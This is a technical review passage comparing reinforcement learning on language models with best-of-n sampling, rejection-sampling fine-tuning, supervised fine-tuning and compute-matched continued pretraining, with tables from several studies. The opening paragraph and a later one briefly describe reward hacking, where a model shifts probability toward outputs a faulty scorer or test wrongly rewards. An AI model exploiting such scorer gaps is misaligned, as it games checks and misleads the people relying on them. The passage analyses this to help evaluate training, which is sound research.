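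*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely outputs, the second of which the scorer wrongly rewards. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the distribution by 0.280 nats and makes the second output less common. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it by only 0.013 nats but exploits the scorer by making the second output more common.

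Matching best-of-n to an RL run by KL divergence may also be impossible in practice. Coste and colleagues' 12,500 samples correspond to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula, while some of their RL runs reached 150 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10⁶⁵ samples to reach the same divergence.

Matching on the training reward is more informative. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score, the curves for RL and best-of-n looked much more alike, although RL peaked at a higher gold score. Researchers can choose *n* so that best-of-n earns the same average reward as the RL checkpoint, and compare traits that the reward did not measure, such as length or flattery. If the checkpoint shows much more of a trait at the same reward, selection among the base model's outputs does not fully explain it.

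## Does supervised fine-tuning on the same data do as well?

Researchers can train the base model on good outputs instead of only selecting them. This comparison arm can use the same prompts and verifier as RL but replace RL's update rule with imitation. If it matches the RL checkpoint, the result doesn't require RL's update rule. Published comparisons disagree about whether it does match, largely because they hold different variables constant.

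### What "matched on data" can mean

A supervised fine-tuning run can share six things with an RL run: the prompts, the verifier, the number of rollouts, the number of training tokens, the number of optimiser steps, and the freshness of the samples (how recent a version of the model wrote them). Chaudhry compared GRPO with RFT on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, matching the prompts, the verifier and the number of rollouts.

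| Budget | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts sampled | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Rollouts used in training | 7,961 | 19,200 |
| Training tokens | 15.9 million | 23.0 million |
| Optimiser steps | 1,992 | 300 |
| Times the model wrote new samples | 1 | 300 |

RFT discards failures, so it has fewer outputs to train on than GRPO does from the same number of rollouts. Going through the kept outputs about six times instead of four would match GRPO's token count, and larger batches would match its number of training steps. But RFT would then use each output about six times, compared with once in GRPO. Sampling more rollouts for RFT would avoid the repetition, but the two methods would no longer use the same number of rollouts.

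Training on fresh samples also conflicts with training both arms on identical text. If each arm samples from its own current model, their outputs differ from the first update onwards. If the supervised arm copies the RL run's outputs, the text is the same but comes from a different model. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) compares RL with SFT for diffusion language models (which refine a whole text instead of writing it token by token) and likewise concludes that matching a single budget does not make such a comparison fair.

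### Who wrote the training outputs

SFT on expert solutions uses text from people or a stronger model. It can teach the model things that are in neither its own attempts nor the verifier, so a win over RL may only mean that the expert was good. One-round RFT trains on the base model's own correct outputs, sampled once. Iterated RFT repeats the sampling, filtering and training for several rounds, usually with outputs from the newest model. Versions include RAFT, which continues training the latest model, and ReST-EM, which retrains the original model in each round.

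A supervised arm can also imitate the RL run itself. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports training the base model to imitate an RL run's archived rollouts, both correct and incorrect, in their original order. This recovered the RL run's performance, and training with a single update per batch closely followed its whole learning curve. Rollouts from the last few steps were often enough to recover the performance. Running the RL algorithm again on the archived rollouts generally made the model collapse.

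This arm shows that a model can learn what RL found through simple imitation, and suggests that much of RL's compute goes into finding a better distribution of outputs. It doesn't show what would have happened without RL, because the rewards shaped the models that wrote the archive. In a checkpoint study, this arm can test whether a trait passes to another model through the text alone.

### GRPO against a tuned baseline

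Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of 73. The curated set contained the mixed-difficulty problems that the base model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts, so that a GRPO group would usually contain both successes and failures. Chaudhry ran each method three times on each set, with different random seeds. All runs trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

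For RFT, the base model generated 192 solutions to each problem. To avoid a weak baseline, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each RFT prompt set, 27 runs in all, and selected the best using separate validation problems. For GRPO, Chaudhry used one recipe adapted from earlier work, with no search.

Chaudhry also registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before training. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the spread between seeds and was in the same direction on a set of harder problems. All three of GRPO's leads met this criterion. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, based on the model's most probable answer. The base model scored 67.3%.

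| Prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead | Lead in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points | 6.0 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points | 7.8 points |

The worst case counts every RFT answer that hit the length limit as right and every GRPO answer that hit it as wrong. The limit probably reduced GRPO's measured advantage, because doubling the limit at test time raised GRPO's lead on the curated prompts to 15.0 points.

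The registered plan included only the curated comparison and specified equal sampling budgets, but RFT had 14,016 rollouts in that comparison and GRPO had 19,200. Although Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results, both used equal numbers of rollouts and show similar leads, so GRPO's extra rollouts are unlikely to explain the result.

Chaudhry expected curation to give RFT most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT did 2.7 points worse on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. Of the 27 problems that curation removed, 20 were ones the base model had failed in all eight initial attempts. For at least 15 of those, the 192 samples included a correct solution, so curation discarded rare successes. The drop is too small to show that this did harm, since re-evaluating the same model on another machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

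Three rounds of iterated RFT on the curated prompts, with each round sampling from the latest model, reached 70.1% accuracy. That is 3.2 points above one-round RFT and 7.7 below GRPO, so iteration closed about 30% of the gap between them. This share is uncertain because the iterated runs also trained on more samples for more steps, and the gain is not much larger than the variation between machines.

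The experiment's main weakness is that one-round RFT hardly improved on the base model's most probable answers, so GRPO's lead over RFT is nearly the same as its gain over the base model. RFT did raise the average accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, but the control run that rewarded only format reached 60.3%. These results therefore don't show that this version of RFT taught the model to count better.

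A different version of RFT might have done as well as GRPO. Chaudhry's version kept every correct solution, so only 595 of the 7,961 outputs in the mixed set came from hard problems. Those problems account for 85% of GRPO's gain from the same prompts. Limiting the number of solutions per problem would have made the training set more balanced. The results also come from one artificial task and one base model.

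The random-reward and format-only controls give better evidence that correct rewards mattered, since neither improved the model's most probable answers to the counting problems. Uninformative rewards can affect other base models differently. On GSM8K's school word problems, however, the format reward raised accuracy from 88.0% to 93.2%, within the range of 92.7% to 93.3% reached with GRPO. Format alone can therefore explain the transfer to school mathematics.

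Neither method expanded coverage. On 100 of the test problems, the base model solved 98.0% within 64 attempts, compared with 95.7% to 96.7% for the GRPO models and 94.0% to 96.3% for the one-round RFT models. These differences amount to a few problems. GRPO was more reliable, raising average sampled accuracy to between 70.1% and 77.1%.

### What fresh samples add

Other studies find a much smaller gap when the supervised arm keeps training on new samples from the current model. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with RAFT on about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model generated four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and RAFT fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with RAFT and to 56.3% with GRPO.

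An improved version, RAFT++, reached 56.1%. It reweights samples that have become slightly out of date within an iteration and clips large updates as GRPO does. The ordering was the same for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 13.1% and reached 25.9% with RAFT, 27.6% with RAFT++ and 28.4% with GRPO.

Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model, while Chaudhry's three rounds closed about 30% of the gap. Chaudhry suggests that resampling and the far larger set of problems could explain the difference, but did not test an RFT arm that refreshed its samples at every step. Formatting probably contributes too. Xiong and colleagues measured 41.3% on MATH-500 before training, well below the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the same base model. Both methods can easily recover accuracy lost to poor formatting, and counting that recovery in the total gain makes them look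 more alike.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested freshness more directly in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. To shorten the reasoning of models that already reasoned well, they removed GRPO's KL penalty and its comparison of each output with its group, and gave a reward of 1 to correct answers of up to 3,500 tokens and 0 to everything else. With these changes, the update is ordinary SFT on the outputs that earn a reward of 1, provided that the current model generated them.

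This method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. ThinkPrune, an RL method with a similar length rule, reached 56.8% accuracy with an average of 2,806 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same filter and the same number of questions, but refreshed the samples only seven times over the equivalent of 350 steps. Outputs became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially. Since the loss and filter stayed the same, stale samples are the most likely cause. The result may not apply to learning harder problems, because these models already had the skill and only had to use it with shorter outputs.

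Resampling helps because the useful training examples change as the model improves. A problem that the base model solves once in 200 attempts adds almost nothing to one-round RFT. If early training raises the success rate to one in ten, the next round of sampling produces many more correct solutions to train on, including some that the base model would rarely have written.

### What failed attempts add

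RFT ignores wrong answers, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. For a large group in which a share *p* of the rollouts is correct, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

GRPO's update combines a weighted SFT update on the correct rollouts with a sign-reversed SFT update on the wrong ones. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) use this split in *RL in Name Only?* to argue that GRPO amounts to a filtered, iterative form of SFT. They leave out the KL penalty and ignore clipping in the derivation.

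Their experiments support the argument when the supervised version learns from both successful and failed rollouts. On GSM8K, this version brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 76.4%, compared with 78.2% for GRPO and 75.0% for supervised training on successes alone. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the same model scored 71.4% with GRPO, 65.9% with both kinds of rollout and 53.6% with successes alone. But for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, successes alone did best on Countdown, with 44.0% against GRPO's 37.7%, so training on failures doesn't always help.

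Calling the two-sided method supervised fine-tuning is also a loose use of the term, since imitation has no counterpart to lowering an output's probability. Format may again hide differences between methods. Samineni and colleagues list a GSM8K score of 0.07% for an instruction-tuned mathematics model before training, which almost certainly understates its ability. Any method that taught the model the required format would show an enormous gain.

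Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of learning from correct and wrong rollouts more fully. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, drawing new samples from the current model throughout. One arm learned only from correct rollouts, which makes it a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), and another learned only from wrong ones.

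| Training signal | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on fresh successes alone achieved 83% of GRPO's gain in pass@1 on MATH, but reduced coverage the most. Training on failures alone came within a point of GRPO and kept the base model's coverage. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since each problem is worth 3.3 points.

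The gradient explains why the arms differ. Suppose the model has three options for the next token, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it picks the first and the answer is wrong, the scores of the three tokens change in the proportions −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The two alternatives gain in proportion to the probabilities they already had. If it picks the second and the answer is right, the changes are −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03. The third token's score falls even if that token would also have led to a correct answer. Repeated many times, these updates concentrate probability on the solutions the model happened to find first.

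Xiong and colleagues saw the same thing during training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs soon became less varied, its progress slowed at around iteration 100, and GRPO overtook it. Changing the clipping rule so that outputs stayed varied improved RAFT++ late in training.

Learning from failures also has limits. It shifts probability to other answers the model was already fairly likely to give, so it depends on some of those being right. In Samineni and colleagues' tests, training on failures alone did about as well as GRPO on GSM8K, but both models scored zero on Countdown. This is probably because they solved almost no Countdown problems before training, so suppressing one wrong answer mostly made other wrong answers more likely. Zhu and colleagues, who tested mostly Qwen models, also found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on failures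 alone.

Training on failed attempts can change traits other than accuracy. Some versions of GRPO spread each rollout's advantage over its tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Samineni and colleagues found that wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and the two-sided supervised method, but not when the model learned from successes alone. Someone comparing checkpoints could mistake the added length for a growing tendency to think carefully. The smaller penalty per token can't be the only cause of longer outputs, since Chaudhry's GRPO models also wrote more with a loss that weighted all tokens equally.

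### What the choice of problems adds

GRPO and RFT also weight the same prompts differently. If a share *p* of a prompt's rollouts are correct, their total weight under GRPO is *p* times their advantage, or √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Under RFT it is *p*. RFT therefore gives a prompt with a 95% success rate 19 times the weight of one with a 5% rate. GRPO gives both of them a weight of 0.22, and a weight of 0.5 to a prompt with a 50% rate.

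Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, similarly derive that the variance of the gradient is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) in a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They used this quantity, along with each problem's initial difficulty and recent progress, to pick 40% of the prompts at each step. Training on those prompts matched or beat training on all of them.

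Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that this built-in selection explains why RL models often do better on unfamiliar data. They worked with models that read images and text, and had the model attempt each training example eight times. They classed an example as easy if all attempts were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on the correct labels, with equal numbers of examples from each group.

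Training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard examples raised its accuracy on familiar photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Training on examples of medium difficulty raised the two scores by 7.3 and 1.4 points. In longer runs, Lu and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT on all the data with SFT on selected examples. The table shows average accuracy over four tests with unfamiliar data.

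| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO on everything | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 62.1% for the last entry, but the four scores behind it average 61.1%.)

Selecting examples was enough for SFT to match or beat GRPO here, so it is risky to credit RL's update rule with better generalisation when the SFT arm used unfiltered data. This result doesn't prove that GRPO's own advantage came from selection. Testing that directly would require GRPO to learn from the hard examples too, which its group comparison prevents.

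The result is compatible with Chaudhry's finding that curation did not help RFT, because the two filters remove different things. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a hard example has a label that the model never produced in eight attempts, and fitting it takes large changes to the weights. RFT trains only on the model's own correct answers, so removing its hard problems discards useful training data and little that could do harm.

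Lu and colleagues also tested a method close to one-round RFT, in which models learned visual reasoning from their own correct answers. It averaged 47.6% and 53.2% for the two model sizes, compared with 48.1% and 53.1% for GRPO. The paper reports no scores for the starting models on these tests, so the similar results could mean that neither method taught the models much.

### Which ingredient each comparison isolates

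| Arms to compare | Ingredient that differs | What else tends to differ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all prompts and on medium ones | Choice of data | Variety of the examples |
| One-round RFT and RFT that resamples at every step | Fresh samples | Number of correct outputs, and so of training tokens |
| RFT that resamples at every step and GRPO | Failed samples | Weight of each prompt |
| GRPO and imitation of its archived rollouts | Update rule | How closely the samples match the model that learns from them |

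Fresh samples seem to account for most of the accuracy difference between one-round RFT and GRPO. Failed samples matter more for variety and coverage, and for accuracy late in training. Their relative importance could change with the task, since no single study ran all of these conditions on the same model and problems.

If RFT produces a trait as strongly as RL does, the trait doesn't depend on RL's update rule, but the reward may still have caused it, because the verifier determines which outputs RFT trains on. A program that passes by exploiting a gap in the tests enters the training set alongside real solutions. SFT on expert solutions removes the verifier but introduces the expert's habits. A cleaner control would train the base model on a random, unchecked sample of its own rollouts. Because the model would be imitating itself, its behaviour should stay about the same on average, and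 a trait that still grew would be a side effect of further training on those prompts.

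## Would more pretraining at the same compute do as well?

Researchers can test whether extra compute alone explains an RL checkpoint's improvement by giving the same base model more next-token training on text, using as much compute as the RL run. This control model gets no rewards and never trains on its own rollouts. If it improves as much as the RL checkpoint, the improvement did not require RL. If it improves less, extra compute on that text can't explain the result, though extra compute on other text might.

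### Counting the operations

A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations to process one token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on the token requires about 6*N* operations. The forward pass, which computes the prediction, takes 2*N*, and the backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes 4*N*. Sampling *D* tokens therefore takes about 2*ND* operations, and training on them takes about 6*ND*.

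An RL run does both, so it costs about 8*ND*. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters trains for 300 steps, with 512 rollouts per step and 4,000 tokens per rollout, including the prompt:

$$D = 300 \times 512 \times 4{,}000 \approx 614 \text{ million tokens}$$

$$C = 8 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (6.14 \times 10^{8}) \approx 3.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

Continued pretraining costs 6*N* per token, so the same compute pays for

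$$\frac{3.4 \times 10^{19}}{6 \times 7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 819 \text{ million tokens}$$

This figure depends on the RL recipe. Many recipes compute a KL penalty with a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. Running this model on every rollout adds 2*ND*. Some recipes skip groups in which every rollout got the same reward. Others keep sampling until they have enough useful groups to fill the batch.

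| RL recipe | Operations | Equivalent continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on every rollout | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 819 million tokens |
| Also runs a reference model | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,024 million tokens |
| Skips half of the rollouts, without a reference model | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 512 million tokens |
| Samples twice as many rollouts to fill each batch, without a reference model | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,024 million tokens |

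Two RL runs with the same number of steps can therefore need controls that differ in size by a factor of two. To size the control correctly, researchers need to know how many tokens the RL run generated and how many it trained on.

These figures are approximate because they omit some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. That computation grows with the length of the text. The figures also don't account for time. A model generates tokens one after another but can train on a whole text at once, so RL usually takes longer than pretraining for the same number of operations. A control matched on hours of computer time would therefore train on more text than one matched on operations.

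Models such as Olmo 3 are pretrained on trillions of tokens, so another 819 million tokens of the same mixture would probably change such a model very little. Compute alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effects of a small RL run. It is a more plausible explanation when the RL run is much larger, or when the extra text concentrates on the skills being tested.

### A pretraining method with two controls

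Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, compared continued pretraining with a form of RL that learns from ordinary text. At one random position in each document, the model writes a thought and then predicts the next token, *x*. The reward is

$$r = \log p(x \mid \text{context, thought}) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid \text{context})$$

where *p̄* comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92.

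RLP's reward comes from predicting text, not from a program that checks answers, so RLP is not outcome-based RL. Its results therefore don't show how RLVR would compare with continued pretraining, but the study shows how a continued-pretraining control works and how it can go wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on 170 million tokens of mathematical and general reasoning data. For one control, they continued pretraining on the same number of tokens. For the other, they used 6 billion tokens from the same collection, which they estimated would match RLP's total compute, including the 16 thoughts it samples per document.

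| Training | Mathematics | Science, most probable answer | Science, sampled answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.0% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 34.2% |
| Continued pretraining, 170 million tokens | 37.1% | 35.8% | 32.2% | 35.0% |
| Continued pretraining, 6 billion tokens | 43.9% | 37.7% | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 49.8% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

(One passage in the paper's appendix gives 35.6% for the 6-billion-token control, but in the main results that figure belongs to a control trained on other text.)

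If the comparison had matched only the input tokens, almost all of RLP's gain would have looked like an effect of the method. The control with matched compute achieved 42% of RLP's average gain and 58% of its gain in mathematics. RLP still scored 5.3 points higher than this control.

However, the controls may have been too weak. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, never exceeded 10⁻⁶, a common value for RL but a very low one for next-token training. Zhang and colleagues, who trained much smaller models, used 10⁻⁶ for RL and 10⁻⁴ for continued pretraining. The RLP controls also processed 6 million tokens per update, so the smaller one received only about 28 updates and the larger one about 1,000. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried training a control with a longer context, which made it worse, but a higher learning rate would have been a more obvious change to test.

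The compute estimate may also be too low. Hatamizadeh and colleagues counted each rollout token as one token of training and called this an upper bound, because generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on it. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, so each rollout token takes about 8*N* operations instead of 6*N*. If the count of rollout tokens is right, a matched control would have needed nearly 8 billion tokens.

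Another comparison in the study used a billion tokens of general pretraining text for both methods, without matching compute. On GSM8K, continued pretraining raised accuracy from 54.2% to 72.9%, and RLP raised it to 74.5%. Continued pretraining therefore achieved 92% of RLP's gain with a fraction of the compute. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, continued pretraining lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 42.0%, while RLP raised it to 56.1%. Which method looks better can depend on the training text and the benchmark.

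Part of RLP's lead also disappeared after further training. When the models trained on a billion tokens of general text all went through the same SFT and RLVR, RLP's lead over continued pretraining fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. The lead shrank more for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model. The researchers took a checkpoint from 19.8 trillion tokens into pretraining, applied RLP for 250 million tokens, and compared it with the model that had completed all 20 trillion. RLP led by 18.5 points before both models went through the same SFT and RLVR, and by 2.8 afterward.

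Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that RLP's gains compound with post-training. The scores do keep rising, but RLP's lead shrinks, which suggests that RLP partly taught something post-training teaches anyway, such as how to present an answer. The 12-billion-parameter base model scored 25.3% on GPQA, no better than guessing among the four options. After SFT and RLVR, without any RLP, it scored 41.4%.

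### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

The trade-off between pretraining and outcome-based RL is easier to measure in chess, where researchers can control the training text and check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on records of human games in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and ran GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if the model found every move in the solution.

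The team did this with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each size, they took checkpoints from 8 to 11 pretraining budgets, gave every checkpoint the same SFT, and ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This let them compare different splits of the same total compute between pretraining and RL. If a checkpoint with more pretraining gave the best result at some budget, the extra pretraining helped more than the RL it replaced would have.

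RL improved pass@1 in all the runs, but when the compute budget was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The researchers also fitted a formula to their runs to predict the best split for other budgets. The predicted best RL share was about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter model, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice.

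The formula helps explain the pattern. It predicts the share of puzzles solved, *R*, from the compute spent on RL:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts unseen games), *T* is the number of pretraining tokens, and *C*<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference amount of compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, so later gains take much more compute than early ones. Additional pretraining raises both the level the model reaches with a given amount of RL and the gain from each tenfold increase. But pretraining has diminishing returns too, so the best share of compute for RL grows with the total budget. The formula applies only before performance levels off.

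For pass@16, however, extra pretraining often produced a larger gain than RL for the same compute. RL left pass@16 almost flat for the three larger models and sometimes lowered it slightly. Shen and colleagues looked at individual moves to find out why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened some wrong moves that the model already preferred.

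The pretraining and RL stages differed in their data as well as their training method. RL used puzzles similar to those in the test. Pretraining used ordinary games, and the researchers had removed any that contained a position from the puzzles. Pretraining on other puzzles with worked solutions might have been a much stronger baseline.

### Direct tests with outcome rewards

Direct comparisons of outcome-based RL and continued pretraining, from the same base model and at matched compute, are hard to find. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of midtraining and RL, which included models trained with only one method for the whole compute budget. Both methods used the same mix of artificial word problems. RL used six rollouts per problem and a reference model, so the researchers treated 100 RL steps of 1,024 problems each as equivalent in compute to 2.1 billion tokens of text.

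Next-token training alone did better than RL alone on new problems with 11 to 14 operations, the range that most of the text covered. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, RL alone gave the highest pass@128 once the budget reached 8.4 billion tokens.

This accounting probably favoured next-token training. The researchers counted every rollout as 2,048 tokens, the maximum combined length of a prompt and response. If the real average was half that, the RL arm used only half its intended compute. The next-token arm also trained on worked solutions, so its results reflect imitation of good solutions as much as extra compute.

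Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, made a different compute-matched comparison, between staged and unified training. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model and trained it to solve logic puzzles about which floor each person in a building lives on. In the staged version, the model finished pretraining, then trained on a 510-million-token collection of worked solutions, and then went through RL. The unified version mixed the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and, in most runs, also into RL. This version treated all the data as text to imitate, and weighted successful rollouts by how rare success was on that puzzle.

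The researchers then compared the best checkpoint each approach reached within each total compute budget. On puzzles of the sizes used in RL, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets, and unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest. Unified training also did better at almost every budget on puzzles larger than any in training. The same compute can therefore produce different results depending on when the model is trained on the text. But no arm used RL's share of the compute to train on text alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

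The staged runs provide indirect evidence, because Song and colleagues varied how many times the model went through the worked solutions. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for the runs with the higher of two learning rates. The new combinations require reasoning steps that the worked solutions show only separately.

| Passes over the worked solutions | Familiar patterns, before RL | New combinations, before RL | New combinations, after RL |
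|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 1.2% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 2.0% | 15.2% |

Extra passes improved accuracy on familiar patterns but hardly helped with new combinations. The RL run sampled about 3.1 million rollouts. If the rollouts were about as long as the worked examples, which averaged 640 tokens including the prompt, RL used roughly as much compute as five more passes. Going from two passes to four added less than 0.2 points on new combinations, so five more would be unlikely to add the 22.7 points that RL did.

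The reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the model practised on the tested kind of puzzle only during RL. The RL prompts included new combinations, which the worked solutions lacked. Training a control on worked solutions to the RL prompts would remove this difference, but that control would be SFT on expert solutions.

Zhang's and Song's results are consistent with each other despite these problems. Next-token training worked well on the kinds of problem demonstrated in the training text, and RL had its clearest advantage on problems that went beyond those kinds. Both studies used very small models and artificial tasks, so the pattern may not hold for large models trained on varied text.

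*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tests whether agents keep the benefit of extra next-token training once RL starts. A model with extra midtraining and one without it both went through SFT and 20 GRPO steps. The midtrained model began about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and stayed ahead at every step. The paper notes that 20 steps are too few to measure what RL adds. The comparison also used one random seed and did not match the two models' compute, so it shows only that early RL did not erase the lead.

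### Text, learning rates and leaked tests

A pretraining baseline with equal compute can use different kinds of text, and each tests a different explanation for the gains from RL. Training on more of the original pretraining mixture tests whether extra training alone explains them. Training on mathematical textbooks and papers tests whether the model only needed more exposure to mathematics. Training on worked solutions also gives the model their authors' knowledge, as SFT on expert solutions does. A study that uses only one kind of text can't rule out the explanations tested by the others.

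Training on narrow text can also damage abilities that the RL run leaves intact. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a separate stage of training on worked puzzles made the model worse at predicting general text and lowered its average score on five general tests. Mixing the same kind of data into ordinary pretraining text largely avoided both losses. A control trained only on narrow text might therefore score lower than the RL model on a general test because it lost more of its earlier abilities, even if RL added no new ones.

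Restarting training can also make continued pretraining look worse than it would have been as part of the original run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining to help the model converge. The control may learn little from the new text if researchers keep that low rate, and may lose some of what it knew if they raise it again.

The learning rate can also have effects that appear only after RL. After two passes over the worked solutions, Song and colleagues' models solved 1.9% of the new combinations with the higher learning rate and 2.1% with the lower one. After the same RL training, they solved 24.5% and 12.7% respectively. With four passes, the lower rate did better after RL, 18.8% against 15.2%. Each figure after RL averages only two runs, but the differences are large enough that a control with one untuned learning rate is poor evidence against continued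 pretraining.

Starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls can avoid the restart. Song and colleagues started their unified runs from a checkpoint saved shortly before the decline and kept the original schedule. In a separate mathematics experiment, Shen and colleagues branched from 14 points in one long pretraining run and lowered the learning rate in each branch, producing 14 finished models with different amounts of pretraining. Outside researchers can do the same only if a developer releases checkpoints from before the decline.

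Finally, the extra text may contain the test questions or their solutions, which would make the control look too strong. Chess positions are easy to compare exactly, so Shen and colleagues could remove whole games that shared a position with the test. Questions in ordinary language are harder to filter because a web page can contain a reworded version, or a discussion of the answer that doesn't quote the question. Text collected after the base model's pretraining data is especially risky because it may include discussion of tests that the base model could not have seen. Test problems written after all the training text avoid this risk for both arms.

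## How much depends on which base model is trained, and how large it is?

The comparison arms described so far all start from the same base model as the RL run, so they can show what RL did to that model but not whether it would do the same to another. To test that, researchers have to apply one RL recipe to several base models and compare each result with the base model it started from.

### What a grid of base models measures

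In the simplest grid, two base models each get a score with and without RL. If *Y* is the score, the gain for base model *b* is

$$G(b) = Y(b, \text{RL}) - Y(b, \text{no RL})$$

The average of *G* over the base models is the main effect of RL. The difference between two gains, *G*(*b*₁) − *G*(*b*₂), is the interaction between RL and the base model. One run on one base model gives a single value of *G* and no information about the interaction.

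The interaction with the base model can be larger than the main effect. In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment, one model's success rate rose by 96 points and another's did not rise, so the average gain of 48 points describes neither model.

RL can also have the same effect on two base models but produce different gains in percentage points. Ideal RL with a pass/fail reward multiplies the odds of success on a problem by a fixed factor. With a factor of 10, a success rate of 2% rises to 17% (a gain of 15 points), 50% rises to 91% (41 points), and 90% rises to 99% (9 points). Researchers should therefore check whether an interaction between RL and the base model remains when they compare odds. They also need several runs per base model, because a difference between two single runs may come from their random seeds.

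### Changing the starting probability on purpose

Released base models differ in data, size and design at once, so a grid of them can reveal an interaction without explaining it. Clay and colleagues isolated one possible cause by changing how often the same model produced the quotation before RL. They raised this rate with SFT on film quotations, 20% of which were the target, or lowered it to zero by training the model away from the target. They then trained every version with RL, rewarding only the complete quotation. The table shows how often each version produced it before and after RL.

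| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
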